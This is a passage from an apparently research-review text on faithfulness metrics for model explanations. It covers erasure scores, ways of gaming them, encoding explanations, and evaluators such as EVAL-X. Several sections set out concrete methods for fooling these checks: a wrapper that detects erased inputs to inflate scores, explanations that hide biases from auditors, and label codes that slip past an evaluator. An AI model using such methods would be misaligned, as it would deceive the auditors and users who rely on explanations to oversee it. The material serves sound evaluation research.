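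*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called AHA to minimize the deletion area and maximize the insertion area. Both areas depend on sorting the pixels by importance. A small change in a pixel's importance usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so sorting gives no useful gradient for training. AHA replaces the strict order with a table that records how strongly each region of the image belongs to each rank, with every row and column adding up to one. If two regions are nearly tied for first place, a mask for the top region covers each of them by about half. The masks then change smoothly with the importance scores, so ordinary gradient training works.

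The main test used a vision transformer and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The table also includes TIS, which runs the classifier on sampled subsets of the image's tokens, and the method of Walker and colleagues. Each score is an average over black, mean-colored and blurred replacements.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Difference | Seconds per image |
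|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.1857 | 0.5544 | 0.3686 | 0.251 |
| Metric-driven search (Walker and colleagues) | 0.1556 | 0.6112 | 0.4556 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 | 0.4961 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 | 0.4731 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three further steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 | 0.5271 | 0.547 |

The one-pass form of AHA scored worse than TIS on insertion and on the difference. AHA moved ahead only after it was trained for three further steps, on the image it was explaining, to optimise the score itself.

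One of the paper's additional tests raises doubts about what AHA learns. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA for one vision transformer and scored its maps on a second one that cuts images into smaller squares. The maps got a difference of 0.650, which is below the 0.715 for an AHA network trained for the second model but above the 0.624 for the metric-driven search, which optimized its maps for that model. The researchers point out that two accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of an object, and they used only correctly classified images. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that a high score on such images is weak evidence that a map captures anything specific to one model.

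### Gaming the score or using a definition

Zhou and Shah argue that definitions and evaluations of explanations are interchangeable, which they call the definition-evaluation duality. Any score defines an explainer, namely the one that outputs the best-scoring explanation. Any explainer $d$ also defines a score,

$$m(x,e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert ,$$

which measures how close an explanation $e$ comes to the explainer's own output. LIME would be perfect by the score built from LIME, and nobody would accept this as evidence for LIME. Beam search's first place on comprehensiveness and sufficiency is circular in the same way.

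The circularity doesn't make the explanation bad. If someone wants to know which words change the output most when removed, a search answers that question better than a method designed for something else. On this view, anyone who accepts comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality should use the search, and distrusting its output is a reason to distrust the scores too. Møller and colleagues argue similarly, on the explicit condition that faithfulness, as the curves define it, is desirable. They add that the ideal insertion curve preserves as much of the output as possible at every number of features, which is already the goal of many explainers.

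The opposing worry is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize for it. A search could exploit details of the formula or quirks in how the model responds to particular fragments, and Zhou and Shah tested for both.

They first checked whether beam search also did well on scores it had not optimized.

| Explainer | Label changes when top word goes (higher is better) | Share of words removed before label changes (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
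|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Beam search | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |

They conclude that beam search performs competitively, and the table supports that. But beam search leads in only one column, and that score is computed from the same sequence of deletions as comprehensiveness, so a method that lowers the confidence quickly will nearly always do well on it. LIME leads in the other two columns, though only slightly in the first. A fourth score, insertion rank correlation, is uninformative because a random ranking does best on it.

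For the second check, they added random noise to each word's rank, with a standard deviation of up to 4 places in sentences that average 19 words. If "superb" ranks high only because removing it confuses the model in one particular fragment, moving a few words in the ranking should ruin the score. Beam search lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the other methods but was still ahead at the highest noise level. This is good evidence against tricks that depend on one exact fragment. It can't rule out tricks that work on most fragments, such as a general tendency of the model to change its answer when certain common words are missing.

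They also compared the attributions with the dataset's human ratings of how positive or negative each word is. Beam search had the second-highest agreement, after LIME. They assume that an accurate sentiment classifier mostly relies on sentiment words, which is reasonable for this dataset, but the comparison still measures agreement with people.

Images offer more room for such tricks because they have far more features. Schinagl and colleagues expect that training on individual pixels would let AHA exploit fine patterns that target weaknesses in the classifier's architecture. They therefore rank whole regions, vary the regions' size and position at random, and penalize isolated peaks in the map. If they are right, the map with the best pixel-level score would not be a good explanation, and the extra constraints have to make up for what the score fails to measure.

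Schinagl and colleagues also checked the result with other scores. AHA did best on ROAD, with 0.555 against 0.543 for TIS, but ROAD is also a deletion test, so it is closely related to AHA's training target. On a score that takes the sizes of the attributions into account, AHA fell behind the metric-driven search.

Hase and colleagues accept optimizing the scores if the model was trained on erased inputs. That training addresses erratic responses to those inputs, but searching for the highest-scoring explanation can mislead even when the model responds sensibly to all of them.

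### Whether the search can justify a wrong label

Gupta and colleagues compare an explanation to a proof. If the classifier still outputs "bird" when only a few pixels are kept, that is supposed to prove that those pixels led to the output. A proof system should be able to prove true statements (completeness) and unable to prove false ones (soundness). Ordinary insertion and sufficiency scores test only completeness.

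One way to test soundness is to search for a mask that supports a label the classifier rejects. In one example, the classifier correctly labeled a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird with a probability of at least 0.99 and gave "frog" at most 0.00001. A mask made for "bird" got an insertion area of about 0.90, but a mask made for "frog" from the same photograph got 0.71. A person who saw only the second result might well believe that the classifier had labeled the photograph a frog.

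Let $f(x,a)$ be the probability of label $a$ for the full image, and let $g(x,a)$ be the insertion area for that label with the map the method made for it. Apart from small floors that keep tiny probabilities from dominating the result, the scores are

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left\{\frac{g(x,a)}{f(x,a)},\,1\right\}, \qquad \text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{f(x,a)}{g(x,a)},\,1\right\}.$$

The best value for both is 1. For each image, Gupta and colleagues compute them for every label and take the lowest value. The frog mask has a soundness of about 0.001, even when the floor of 0.001 replaces the true probability.

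The same problem can arise when the model behaves normally. The classifier in the worked example gives "superb acting but dull" a 0.10 probability of being negative. Inserting the words from last to first produces "dull", "but dull", "acting but dull" and the full review, with negative probabilities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.10. The average is 0.55, so the soundness is 0.10/0.55 = 0.18. The ranking is right that "dull" counts as evidence for "negative", but the classifier had stronger evidence for "positive" in "superb", which was inserted last. Soundness can therefore be low even when the map is right about the model. A low score does mean that a confident response to a few selected features is poor evidence that they decided the outcome, because other features can be selected to produce a confident response for the opposite outcome.

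Gupta and colleagues found that two common ways of making masks look natural also make them sounder. One penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, and the other searches for a coarse mask and enlarges it. Both make it harder for a search to pick out scattered pixels that happen to favor a wrong label. The table shows results for their mask search, with and without these restrictions, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with ResNet50. It also includes an earlier mask method by Phang and colleagues.

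| Map | Insertion | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask search with both restrictions | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Weaker smoothness penalty | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| No enlarging | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Loosening either restriction improved insertion but made soundness much worse. Someone choosing among the three versions of the search by insertion alone would pick one whose masks more easily support wrong labels.

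Soundness is easy to game as well. A random map gets 0.69 because it doesn't support any label, including the wrong ones. The method of Phang and colleagues makes a mask for the top label and returns the same mask for every other label, so it never produces a mask designed to support a wrong label. When Gupta and colleagues did the same with their own method, its soundness rose sharply and its completeness did not fall. To catch this, they also measure completeness on labels that the classifier did not choose but gave a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one mask do badly on this measure. But all of these scores could also be maximised by search, since computing them requires only the image, the maps and the model. An explainer could search, label by label, for a map whose insertion area matches the label's probability.

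## Changing the model's answers on erased inputs

An erasure score depends on both the explanation and the model. Beam search and AHA keep the model fixed and look for explanations that score well. Someone who controls the model can instead keep the explanations and change how the model responds to erased inputs. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) used this approach to greatly raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores while leaving the predictions on ordinary texts almost unchanged.

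### How the wrapper works

The method relies on erased texts being easy to recognize. In the paper's example, a classifier labels the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." positive, and the rationale is "like acting is great". Removing it leaves "I this movie. The", which nobody would write as a review. A second network can learn to tell such fragments from whole reviews, so a system can give the classifier's normal answers to reviews and different answers to fragments.

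Hsia and colleagues call the second network a case detector. With two classes, it sorts texts into five cases: a whole text, a rationale from a positive text, a rationale from a negative text, and what remains of a positive or a negative text after the rationale is removed. A program can make the training examples automatically by running the explanation method on each training text, splitting the text into rationale and remainder, and recording which piece is which.

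The detector and the original classifier together form a wrapper, which follows three rules.

1. If the text is whole, return the original classifier's answer.
2. If it is a rationale from a positive text, return a confidence of 1 in "positive".
3. If it is the remainder of a positive text, return a confidence of 0 in "positive".

The same applies to negative texts. The scores track confidence in the class predicted for the whole text, but the wrapper receives each fragment without the whole text, so the detector has to identify the class from the fragment.

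### The highest possible scores

Let $c$ be the model's confidence on the whole text, $a$ its confidence without the rationale, and $b$ its confidence on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is $c - a$ and sufficiency is $c - b$. Since $a$ can't go below 0 and $b$ can't go above 1, comprehensiveness is at most $c$ and sufficiency is at least $c - 1$. In the example, $c$ is 0.7.

| System | Without rationale | Rationale alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
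|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Wrapper | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so they report the wrapper's −0.3 as 0.3 and add the two scores instead of subtracting.

The difference equals $b - a$, so it cannot exceed 1, and a wrapper with a perfect detector reaches 1 on every text. The original confidence only determines how this total is split between the two scores. If the classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.99, comprehensiveness can reach 0.99, but sufficiency can be no better than −0.01. With two classes, sufficiency can approach −0.5 only if that probability is barely above 0.5, which limits comprehensiveness to about 0.5.

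### Results on ERASER

Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on five ERASER datasets, using 110-million-parameter BERT models for both the classifier and the detector. They took the 10% of tokens with the highest attributions as the rationale. They trained a new detector for each combination of classifier and explanation method, including a baseline that highlights random tokens. The table gives scores without and with the wrapper, using ERASER's sign convention for sufficiency.

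| Dataset | Highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Movies | LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| BoolQ | Integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.00 → −0.25 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
| BoolQ | LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | −0.08 → −0.26 | 0.16 → 1.00 |
| MultiRC | Attention | 0.28 → 0.68 | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.11 → 0.50 |
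| MultiRC | LIME | 0.31 → 0.77 | 0.23 → 0.04 | 0.07 → 0.73 |
| MultiRC | Random | 0.10 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.29 | −0.29 → 0.47 |

The average difference across explanation methods rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on Movies and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. The classifier's F1 score, which measures its performance on the actual task, stayed at 92.4 on Movies and 58.4 on BoolQ. On MultiRC it fell from 71.4 to as low as 70.3, presumably because the detector mistook some whole texts for fragments.

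On MultiRC, random highlights with the wrapper got a difference of 0.47, while none of the real methods got more than 0.11 without it. This lead comes entirely from comprehensiveness, since the wrapped random highlights still had worse sufficiency than the real methods.

Once the wrapper is in place, the scores mostly depend on the detector's accuracy. On BoolQ, Hsia and colleagues report detector accuracies of 91.8% for attention, 99.3% for integrated gradients and 99.8% for LIME, with corresponding differences of 0.75, 0.98 and 1.00. The ranking of the methods therefore reflects how easily BERT recognizes their fragments, and is weak evidence of how faithful the highlights are.

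Some of the printed results are probably copying errors. Movies and BoolQ have identical random scores, and Evidence Inference and FEVER have identical attention scores. Without the random highlights, the average still rises from 0.21 to 0.79 on Movies and from 0.08 to 0.91 on BoolQ, so the main finding doesn't depend on the random scores.

The claim that the explanations stay the same is also stronger for attention weights than for LIME. Attention weights come from running the classifier on the whole text, and the detector recognized whole texts 99% of the time. But the shortened copies that LIME uses don't belong to any of the detector's five cases. If LIME queried the wrapped system, the way the detector classified these copies could change the highlights.

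### What a benchmark should reward

A high comprehensiveness score can't be good evidence about how the classifier processes a whole review, because the wrapper raises the score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing that processing. One could argue that the wrapped scores are correct and that the highlights became more faithful, since removing the rationale does reduce the wrapped system's confidence to zero. But someone who looks at the highlights wants to know why the classifier labeled the whole review positive, and the wrapper changes only the answers on erased inputs.

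Zhou and Shah's defense of optimizing the scores doesn't cover this case, because their search changes the highlights the user sees, while the wrapper improves only the score.

Hsia and colleagues propose judging benchmarks by whether serious efforts to improve the score lead to better technology. They don't consider such efforts cheating if people follow the rules, because benchmarks exist to encourage them. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail this standard because a detector for broken sentences is enough to improve them. Hsia and colleagues still think better measures may be possible, and point out that researchers proposed and criticized many definitions of privacy before settling on differential privacy, which is mathematically rigorous. They also attack EVAL-X, a score designed to catch explanations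 that encode the label.

DeYoung and colleagues claimed less for ERASER than this criticism might suggest. They preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard", did not claim that their scores were the best ones, and called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. The problem remains, but the wrapper mainly refutes a use of the scores that they had not fully endorsed.

### Who controls the model

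The wrapper works only for someone who controls the model. If a benchmark's organizers choose and run the classifier, participants can submit only explanations. They can still search for high-scoring highlights, but they can't change how the classifier responds to erased texts. Zhou and Shah's comparison of LIME with beam search likewise varied only the explanations.

ERASER also allows comparisons between models that supply their own rationales, so a participant who submits both the model and the rationales could add a wrapper. ERASER's random baselines might expose a crude wrapper that treats all erased texts alike, since random highlights would then score well too. But a detector trained to recognize one method's fragments might not react to random ones. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for random highlights, so their experiment doesn't show whether it would.

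The same conflict of interest can arise outside research. In the United States, lenders must give rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the decision, as Shanklin and colleagues describe, and may use explanation methods to produce them. The lender then controls both the model and the explanation. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs could not inspect the system for a wrapper. Hsia and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, someone could invent an explanation method that hides a model's biases and still scores well.

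Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, had already used the difference between ordinary and altered inputs to make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations of biased classifiers. Their attack made the explanations false, whereas Hsia and colleagues aim to keep the explanations and change only their scores. Erasure scores also query the model on altered inputs, so they can't be relied on to catch false explanations of this kind. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) argues that scores based on small changes to the input have problems similar to LIME's. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack and tested whether several scores could detect the false explanations. One score, which is related to sufficiency and changes the supposedly unimportant features, failed in two comparisons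 to rate the correct explanations above the false ones.

Hsia and colleagues acknowledge that a wrapper is harder to build when erased inputs look ordinary. In most ERASER datasets, annotators marked whole sentences as evidence. Removing a sentence leaves a shorter text that is still grammatical, so there would be fewer signs of erasure to detect. Hsia and colleagues did not test images, but Rong and colleagues found that a small network can locate pixels replaced with a fixed color almost perfectly, which suggests that a wrapper would work on images too. Training on random erasures is a safeguard only if the evaluator does the training or can verify it.

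The evaluator can influence the result even when the model and explanations are fixed. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) examines this possibility and notes that faithfulness scores have at least three settings that someone must choose, such as the replacement rule.

### Ordinary training choices

Developers can shift the scores in the same way without meaning to. Doubling all of a model's raw class scores makes the model more confident but leaves its predictions unchanged. In the two-class example, the confidence on the whole review would rise from 0.70 to 0.84 and the confidence without the rationale would fall from 0.40 to 0.31, so comprehensiveness would rise from 0.30 to 0.54 for the same rationale. Training for longer might cause a milder version of this effect.

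Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that models can also differ in how high a score any explanation can get. They start with two linear models that have four inputs, each equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4 .$$

Both models output 1, and each input's contribution is its coefficient, so the correct ranking is known. Removing the inputs of $f_1$ in that order lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average comprehensiveness of 0.75. For $f_2$, the output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an average of 0.90. Sufficiency is also better for $f_2$, at 0.35 versus 0.50. Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but the explanation of $f_2$ scores better because the model relies mostly on one input. Edin and colleagues note that different training data, training strategies or random seeds can produce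 such differences between models.

The way a model combines its inputs matters too. Edin and colleagues compare a model that needs either of two inputs, like the film review where "superb" or "moving" was enough, with one that needs both:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4) .$$

Removing one input from $f_3$ changes nothing, while removing $x_1$ from $f_4$ lowers the output by 0.7. The best possible comprehensiveness is therefore higher for $f_4$ (0.925) than for $f_3$ (0.60). For sufficiency, where lower is better, $f_3$ has the better best possible value (0.325, compared with 0.65 for $f_4$).

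Real language models differ just as much. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of erasing the words in 339 short Yelp reviews. The average upper limit was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

They found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compare such scores across models, including some that claim a training strategy makes models more interpretable. One of the eleven, by Hase and colleagues, found lower comprehensiveness after training on erased inputs. Hase and colleagues searched for the best explanation each time, so their result may partly reflect a lower maximum possible score for the retrained models.

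Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}} .$$

Both linear models then get a comprehensiveness of 1, as they should. For longer texts, the limits are estimated with beam search, which took about a minute for a hundred-word input to BERT. Across five datasets of longer texts, the rank correlation between the original and normalized comprehensiveness scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.93 for ranking models and from 0.81 to 0.99 for ranking explanation methods. Normalization therefore affects comparisons of methods on the same model much less than comparisons between models.

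Dividing by a random baseline is a correction that takes less computation. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does this after an initial normalization meant to make comparisons across models fairer. But a random order gets an average comprehensiveness of 0.625 on both linear models. Dividing by it gives 1.20 for $f_1$ and 1.44 for $f_2$, so the gap remains.

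Rescaling by the limits removes that gap, but it wouldn't reveal a wrapper, because the limits would come from the wrapped model. If removing the top words reduces the confidence to zero at every step, the explanation reaches the upper limit, so its normalized comprehensiveness is 1.

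## Explanations that encode the prediction

Some classifiers produce their own highlights. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a review, and another, the predictor, labels the review from those words alone. Hsia and colleagues describe how such a system can get the right labels without explaining anything. Suppose the selector picks a full stop when it classifies a review as positive and a comma when it classifies one as negative. The predictor only has to learn which mark goes with which label to be as accurate as the selector, and the user sees only that mark highlighted.

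This is encoding because the choice of token reveals the label. The token itself doesn't, since good and bad reviews both contain full stops. Sufficiency can't detect this, because the predictor only ever used the selected token, so its confidence stays the same when all the others are removed. Ordinary training can produce such a code, whereas the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues used against ERASER has to be built on purpose.

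### How a selector learns a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trace the problem to training the selector and the predictor together. Two well-known methods, L2X and INVASE, do this. Their attraction is speed, because a trained selector explains a new input in one pass. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log q_{\text{pred}}(y \mid m(x,s)) - \lambda R(s)\bigr],$$

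where $s$ is the selector's choice of features, $m(x,s)$ is the input with everything else masked, and $q_{\text{pred}}$ is the probability that the predictor gives the label $y$. The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of selected features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. L2X fixes the number of features instead of penalizing it.

This formula doesn't require the selected values to be evidence for the label. The selector has access to the whole input, so it can predict the label and encode it in which features it selects. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature per input. An image of a handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and there are only ten digits, so each digit can have its own pixel. There are 306,936 possible pairs of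 pixels, which is enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well as labels.

L2X did learn such a code. When it could select only one pixel per image, its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that used all the pixels.

A less extreme form of encoding hides only part of the reasoning. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. They call features like troponin, which determine which other features are useful, control flow features. A jointly trained system can omit troponin from the explanation because the predictor can infer the result from which image the selector chose. They prove that the preferred solution does omit control flow features. A doctor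 shown a highlighted X-ray would not learn that it was chosen because of the blood test.

### Testing selections with a separate evaluator

To catch codes, Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, a separate model that takes no part in the selector's training. It learns from inputs in which a coin flip decides whether each feature is visible, together with the true labels. Its training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x,r))\bigr],$$

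where $r$ is the random mask. The mask has nothing to do with the label, so the evaluator can't learn any meaning for it. With enough data and training, it outputs the probability of each label given the visible values.

To test an explanation, a program gives EVAL-X only the selected features and compares EVAL-X's accuracy with the predictor's. The punctuation code fails this test because EVAL-X's training data included full stops in both positive and negative reviews. ROAR can't provide the same protection because it trains a new model on the masks that carry the code.

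Jethani and colleagues also built REAL-X, an explainer based on this principle. Its predictor trains on random masks, so it can't adapt to the selector's choices. A control, BASE-X, uses the same optimization procedure but trains the predictor and selector jointly. These are the results on MNIST.

| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
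| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The pixels L2X selected were almost useless to a model that had not learned the code. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X suggests that joint training causes most of the problem, not the optimization procedure. But REAL-X should do well on this test because it trains its selector against a predictor built the same way as EVAL-X.

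A selection can score low on EVAL-X without encoding the prediction, because some images are out-of-distribution for EVAL-X too. Its training hides pixels by coin flip, which leaves about 392 of the 784 visible, so images with only a handful of visible pixels almost never occur in training. This hardly matters for L2X, because one background pixel can't identify a digit. It may matter for INVASE, which selected much the same pixels for every digit, apparently because it optimized poorly. Selections that barely vary can't encode much, so part of INVASE's drop may come from EVAL-X's errors on unfamiliar images. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features and found similar results, but training a model for every subset of 784 pixels is infeasible.

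They also tested 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's predictor got 75.0% right and EVAL-X 54.0%, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists then ranked the four explainers on 50 X-rays by whether the highlighted regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57. This ranking tests plausibility, but it is useful here because the evidence for an enlarged heart is unlikely to lie outside the heart and chest margins.

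### Beating the evaluator with typical words

EVAL-X catches arbitrary codes like the full stop. Hsia and colleagues defeated it with a code made of words that really are associated with the label. They first run the classifier on the whole review to get its predicted label $\hat{y}$. They then score every token $T$ in the review by how typical it is of that label,

$$\frac{\text{frequency of } T \text{ in training texts labeled } \hat{y}}{\text{frequency of } T \text{ in other training texts}},$$

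and highlight the $k$ tokens with the highest ratios. If "superb" were eight times as frequent in positive reviews as in negative ones, it would have a ratio of 8 when the prediction is positive and 1/8 when it is negative.

Jethani and colleagues had said that encoding should show up as a sharp fall in accuracy, which Hsia and colleagues took to mean a drop of more than 10%. On the Movies dataset, accuracy on full texts was 92.5%. The evaluator's accuracy on typical tokens, averaged over five training runs, was as follows.

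| Tokens highlighted | Accuracy of EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

The test therefore detects the code at one and five tokens but misses it at ten or more. The ten-token result is borderline, because the evaluator's accuracy had a spread of 5.4 points between runs and some runs may have fallen below the cutoff. The attack clearly succeeds at twenty tokens or more.

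A high EVAL-X score for these highlights is reasonable if the goal is to test whether features are informative, because "superb" is evidence of a positive review and EVAL-X tests whether the selected values predict the label. But then EVAL-X, like ROAR, doesn't measure faithfulness. If two classifiers both label a review positive, one because of its adjectives and the other because of its length, they get identical highlights and identical scores.

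Someone who can run the evaluator can write an explainer that doesn't need typical words. The explainer gives EVAL-X each token of the review on its own and highlights one for which EVAL-X outputs $\hat{y}$. The evaluation then repeats that query, so the evaluator agrees with the classifier whenever such a token exists. The token could be a comma, if EVAL-X outputs $\hat{y}$ for a comma alone.

Keeping the evaluator secret offers only partial protection, because anyone with the training data can train similar evaluators. Hsia and colleagues trained four imitation evaluators and chose tokens by majority vote. With a single token, the real evaluator scored 84.0%, compared with 61.5% for the most typical token. It scored 80.0% with ten tokens, 83.0% with fifty and 91.0% with a hundred. An attack based on only one imitation evaluator was less reliable, with a spread of around 11 points for single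 tokens.

### Attributions that depend on the label

Many ordinary attribution methods also select the evidence for one label and leave out the rest. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call a method class-dependent if its scores for the same input change with the class it explains. LIME, SHAP, GradCAM and integrated gradients are all class-dependent. When such a method explains the true label, its highlights can leak that label.

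Their example is a hospital note that reads "pt denies chest pain". Given the whole note, the patient may have a 55% chance of being readmitted, but without the word "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. If the patient was readmitted, an explainer that uses this outcome gives "denies" a low score, and the remaining highlights predict the outcome better than the whole note did. If the patient was not readmitted, the explainer would play down the evidence for readmission. A test that measures how well the highlights predict the true label rewards the explainer in both cases.

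Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that a method with no access to the true label can't outperform the full input on average. Explaining the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label therefore prevents this leakage, but not overconfidence on individual inputs. If a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying and a clinician has time to read only the passages highlighted for that prediction, the clinician may miss the almost equally strong evidence that the patient will survive.

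They propose methods that try to preserve the probabilities of all the classes, which they call distribution-aware. SHAP-KL uses the Shapley value but changes what a set of features $s$ is worth:

$$v_x(s) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid m(x,s))\bigr).$$

The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if the visible features give the same probabilities as the full input, and positive otherwise. In the readmission example, ordinary SHAP would value the note without "denies" at 0.80, more than the 0.55 for the whole note. SHAP-KL values the note without "denies" at −0.16 and the whole note at 0. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce such values in one pass.

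They tested these methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes, using an evaluator trained on random masks. When class-dependent methods explained the true label, many scored better with some of the features than with all of them. Leakage was probably the main cause. An imperfect evaluator could also produce this result, but SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which provably can't leak the label on average, exceeded the full-input score only slightly and on one dataset each. Their excess gives an idea of the evaluator's error, and it was smaller than the excess of the class-dependent methods.

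The table compares the new methods with their class-dependent counterparts, which here explain the predicted label. The score is the average log probability of the true label as a program adds features in order of importance. It is never positive, and higher is better.

| Data | SHAP-S | SHAP-KL | FastSHAP | FastSHAP-KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.088 | −0.075 |
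| Retinal photographs | −1.623 | −1.596 | −1.851 | −1.400 |
| Discharge notes | −0.614 | −0.618 | −0.627 | −0.634 |

The new methods did better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the notes. In three of the six comparisons the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, and the new method scored better in all three. But GradCAM beat both new methods on heart recordings, with a score of −0.069, and LIME tied for first on the notes. The best possible ranking for this score is distribution-aware, but neither new method maximizes the score directly, so a class-dependent method can still beat them.

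Class-dependent methods are appropriate when the reader wants evidence for the same outcome on every input, for example when looking for the parts of molecules that stop a bacterium from growing. They can mislead when the explained class varies from input to input and the reader mistakes the highlights for a balanced summary.

### A definition of encoding

The punctuation code and the missing troponin look quite different. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, cover both with one definition. They treat an explanation as having two parts, the set $v$ of selected features and the values $a$ of those features. Let $E_v$ be 1 if the explainer selects exactly the set $v$, and 0 otherwise. The explanation encodes if, for explanations that occur with more than zero probability,

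$$q(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq q(y \mid x_v = a).$$

The right side is the probability of the label over all inputs in which those features have those values. The left side is the same probability, but only over those inputs for which the explainer also selected those features. If the two differ, the selection carries information about the label beyond what the values provide.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a diagnosis of pneumonia or a cold. To add numbers to their example, suppose half of the patients have pneumonia and a lab test gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time. Height and hair color are unrelated to either illness. The explainer shows the patient's height if the test is positive and hair color if it is negative.

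| Information about the patient | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|
| Tall | 0.50 |
| Tall, and the explainer chose to show height | 0.90 |
| Fair hair | 0.50 |
| Fair hair, and the explainer chose to show hair color | 0.10 |

A model that learns from these explanations can diagnose 90% of the patients correctly, even though neither displayed feature is informative. All the predictive information comes from the test, which the explanations never display.

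Other cases are harder to spot because the highlighted words look sensible. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an explainer can use the verdict on the film, "not great", to choose its highlight, but highlight "terrible" because it signals a negative review more strongly. The attack with typical words also counts as encoding under this definition. Some reviews that contain "superb" are negative overall, but if the explainer displays "superb" as its top word, the classifier probably labeled the whole review positive.

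An explanation that doesn't encode has a property that Puli and colleagues call "what you see is what you get". The displayed values account for everything the explanation reveals about the label. An explainer that always shows the same features has this property automatically, even if they are useless.

In the definition, $y$ can stand for either the true labels in a dataset or a model's predictions. Someone explaining a model should use its predictions, and train EVAL-X on them instead of the true labels.

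### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of detection. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get its best possible value. It strongly detects encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores above every explanation that does.

They compare the scores on an example with three fair coins. With probability 0.9, the label copies the first coin if the third lands heads, and the second coin if the third lands tails. The third coin is a switch, like troponin. An explainer that displays only the coin the switch points to is encoding, because its choice of coin reveals how the third coin landed.

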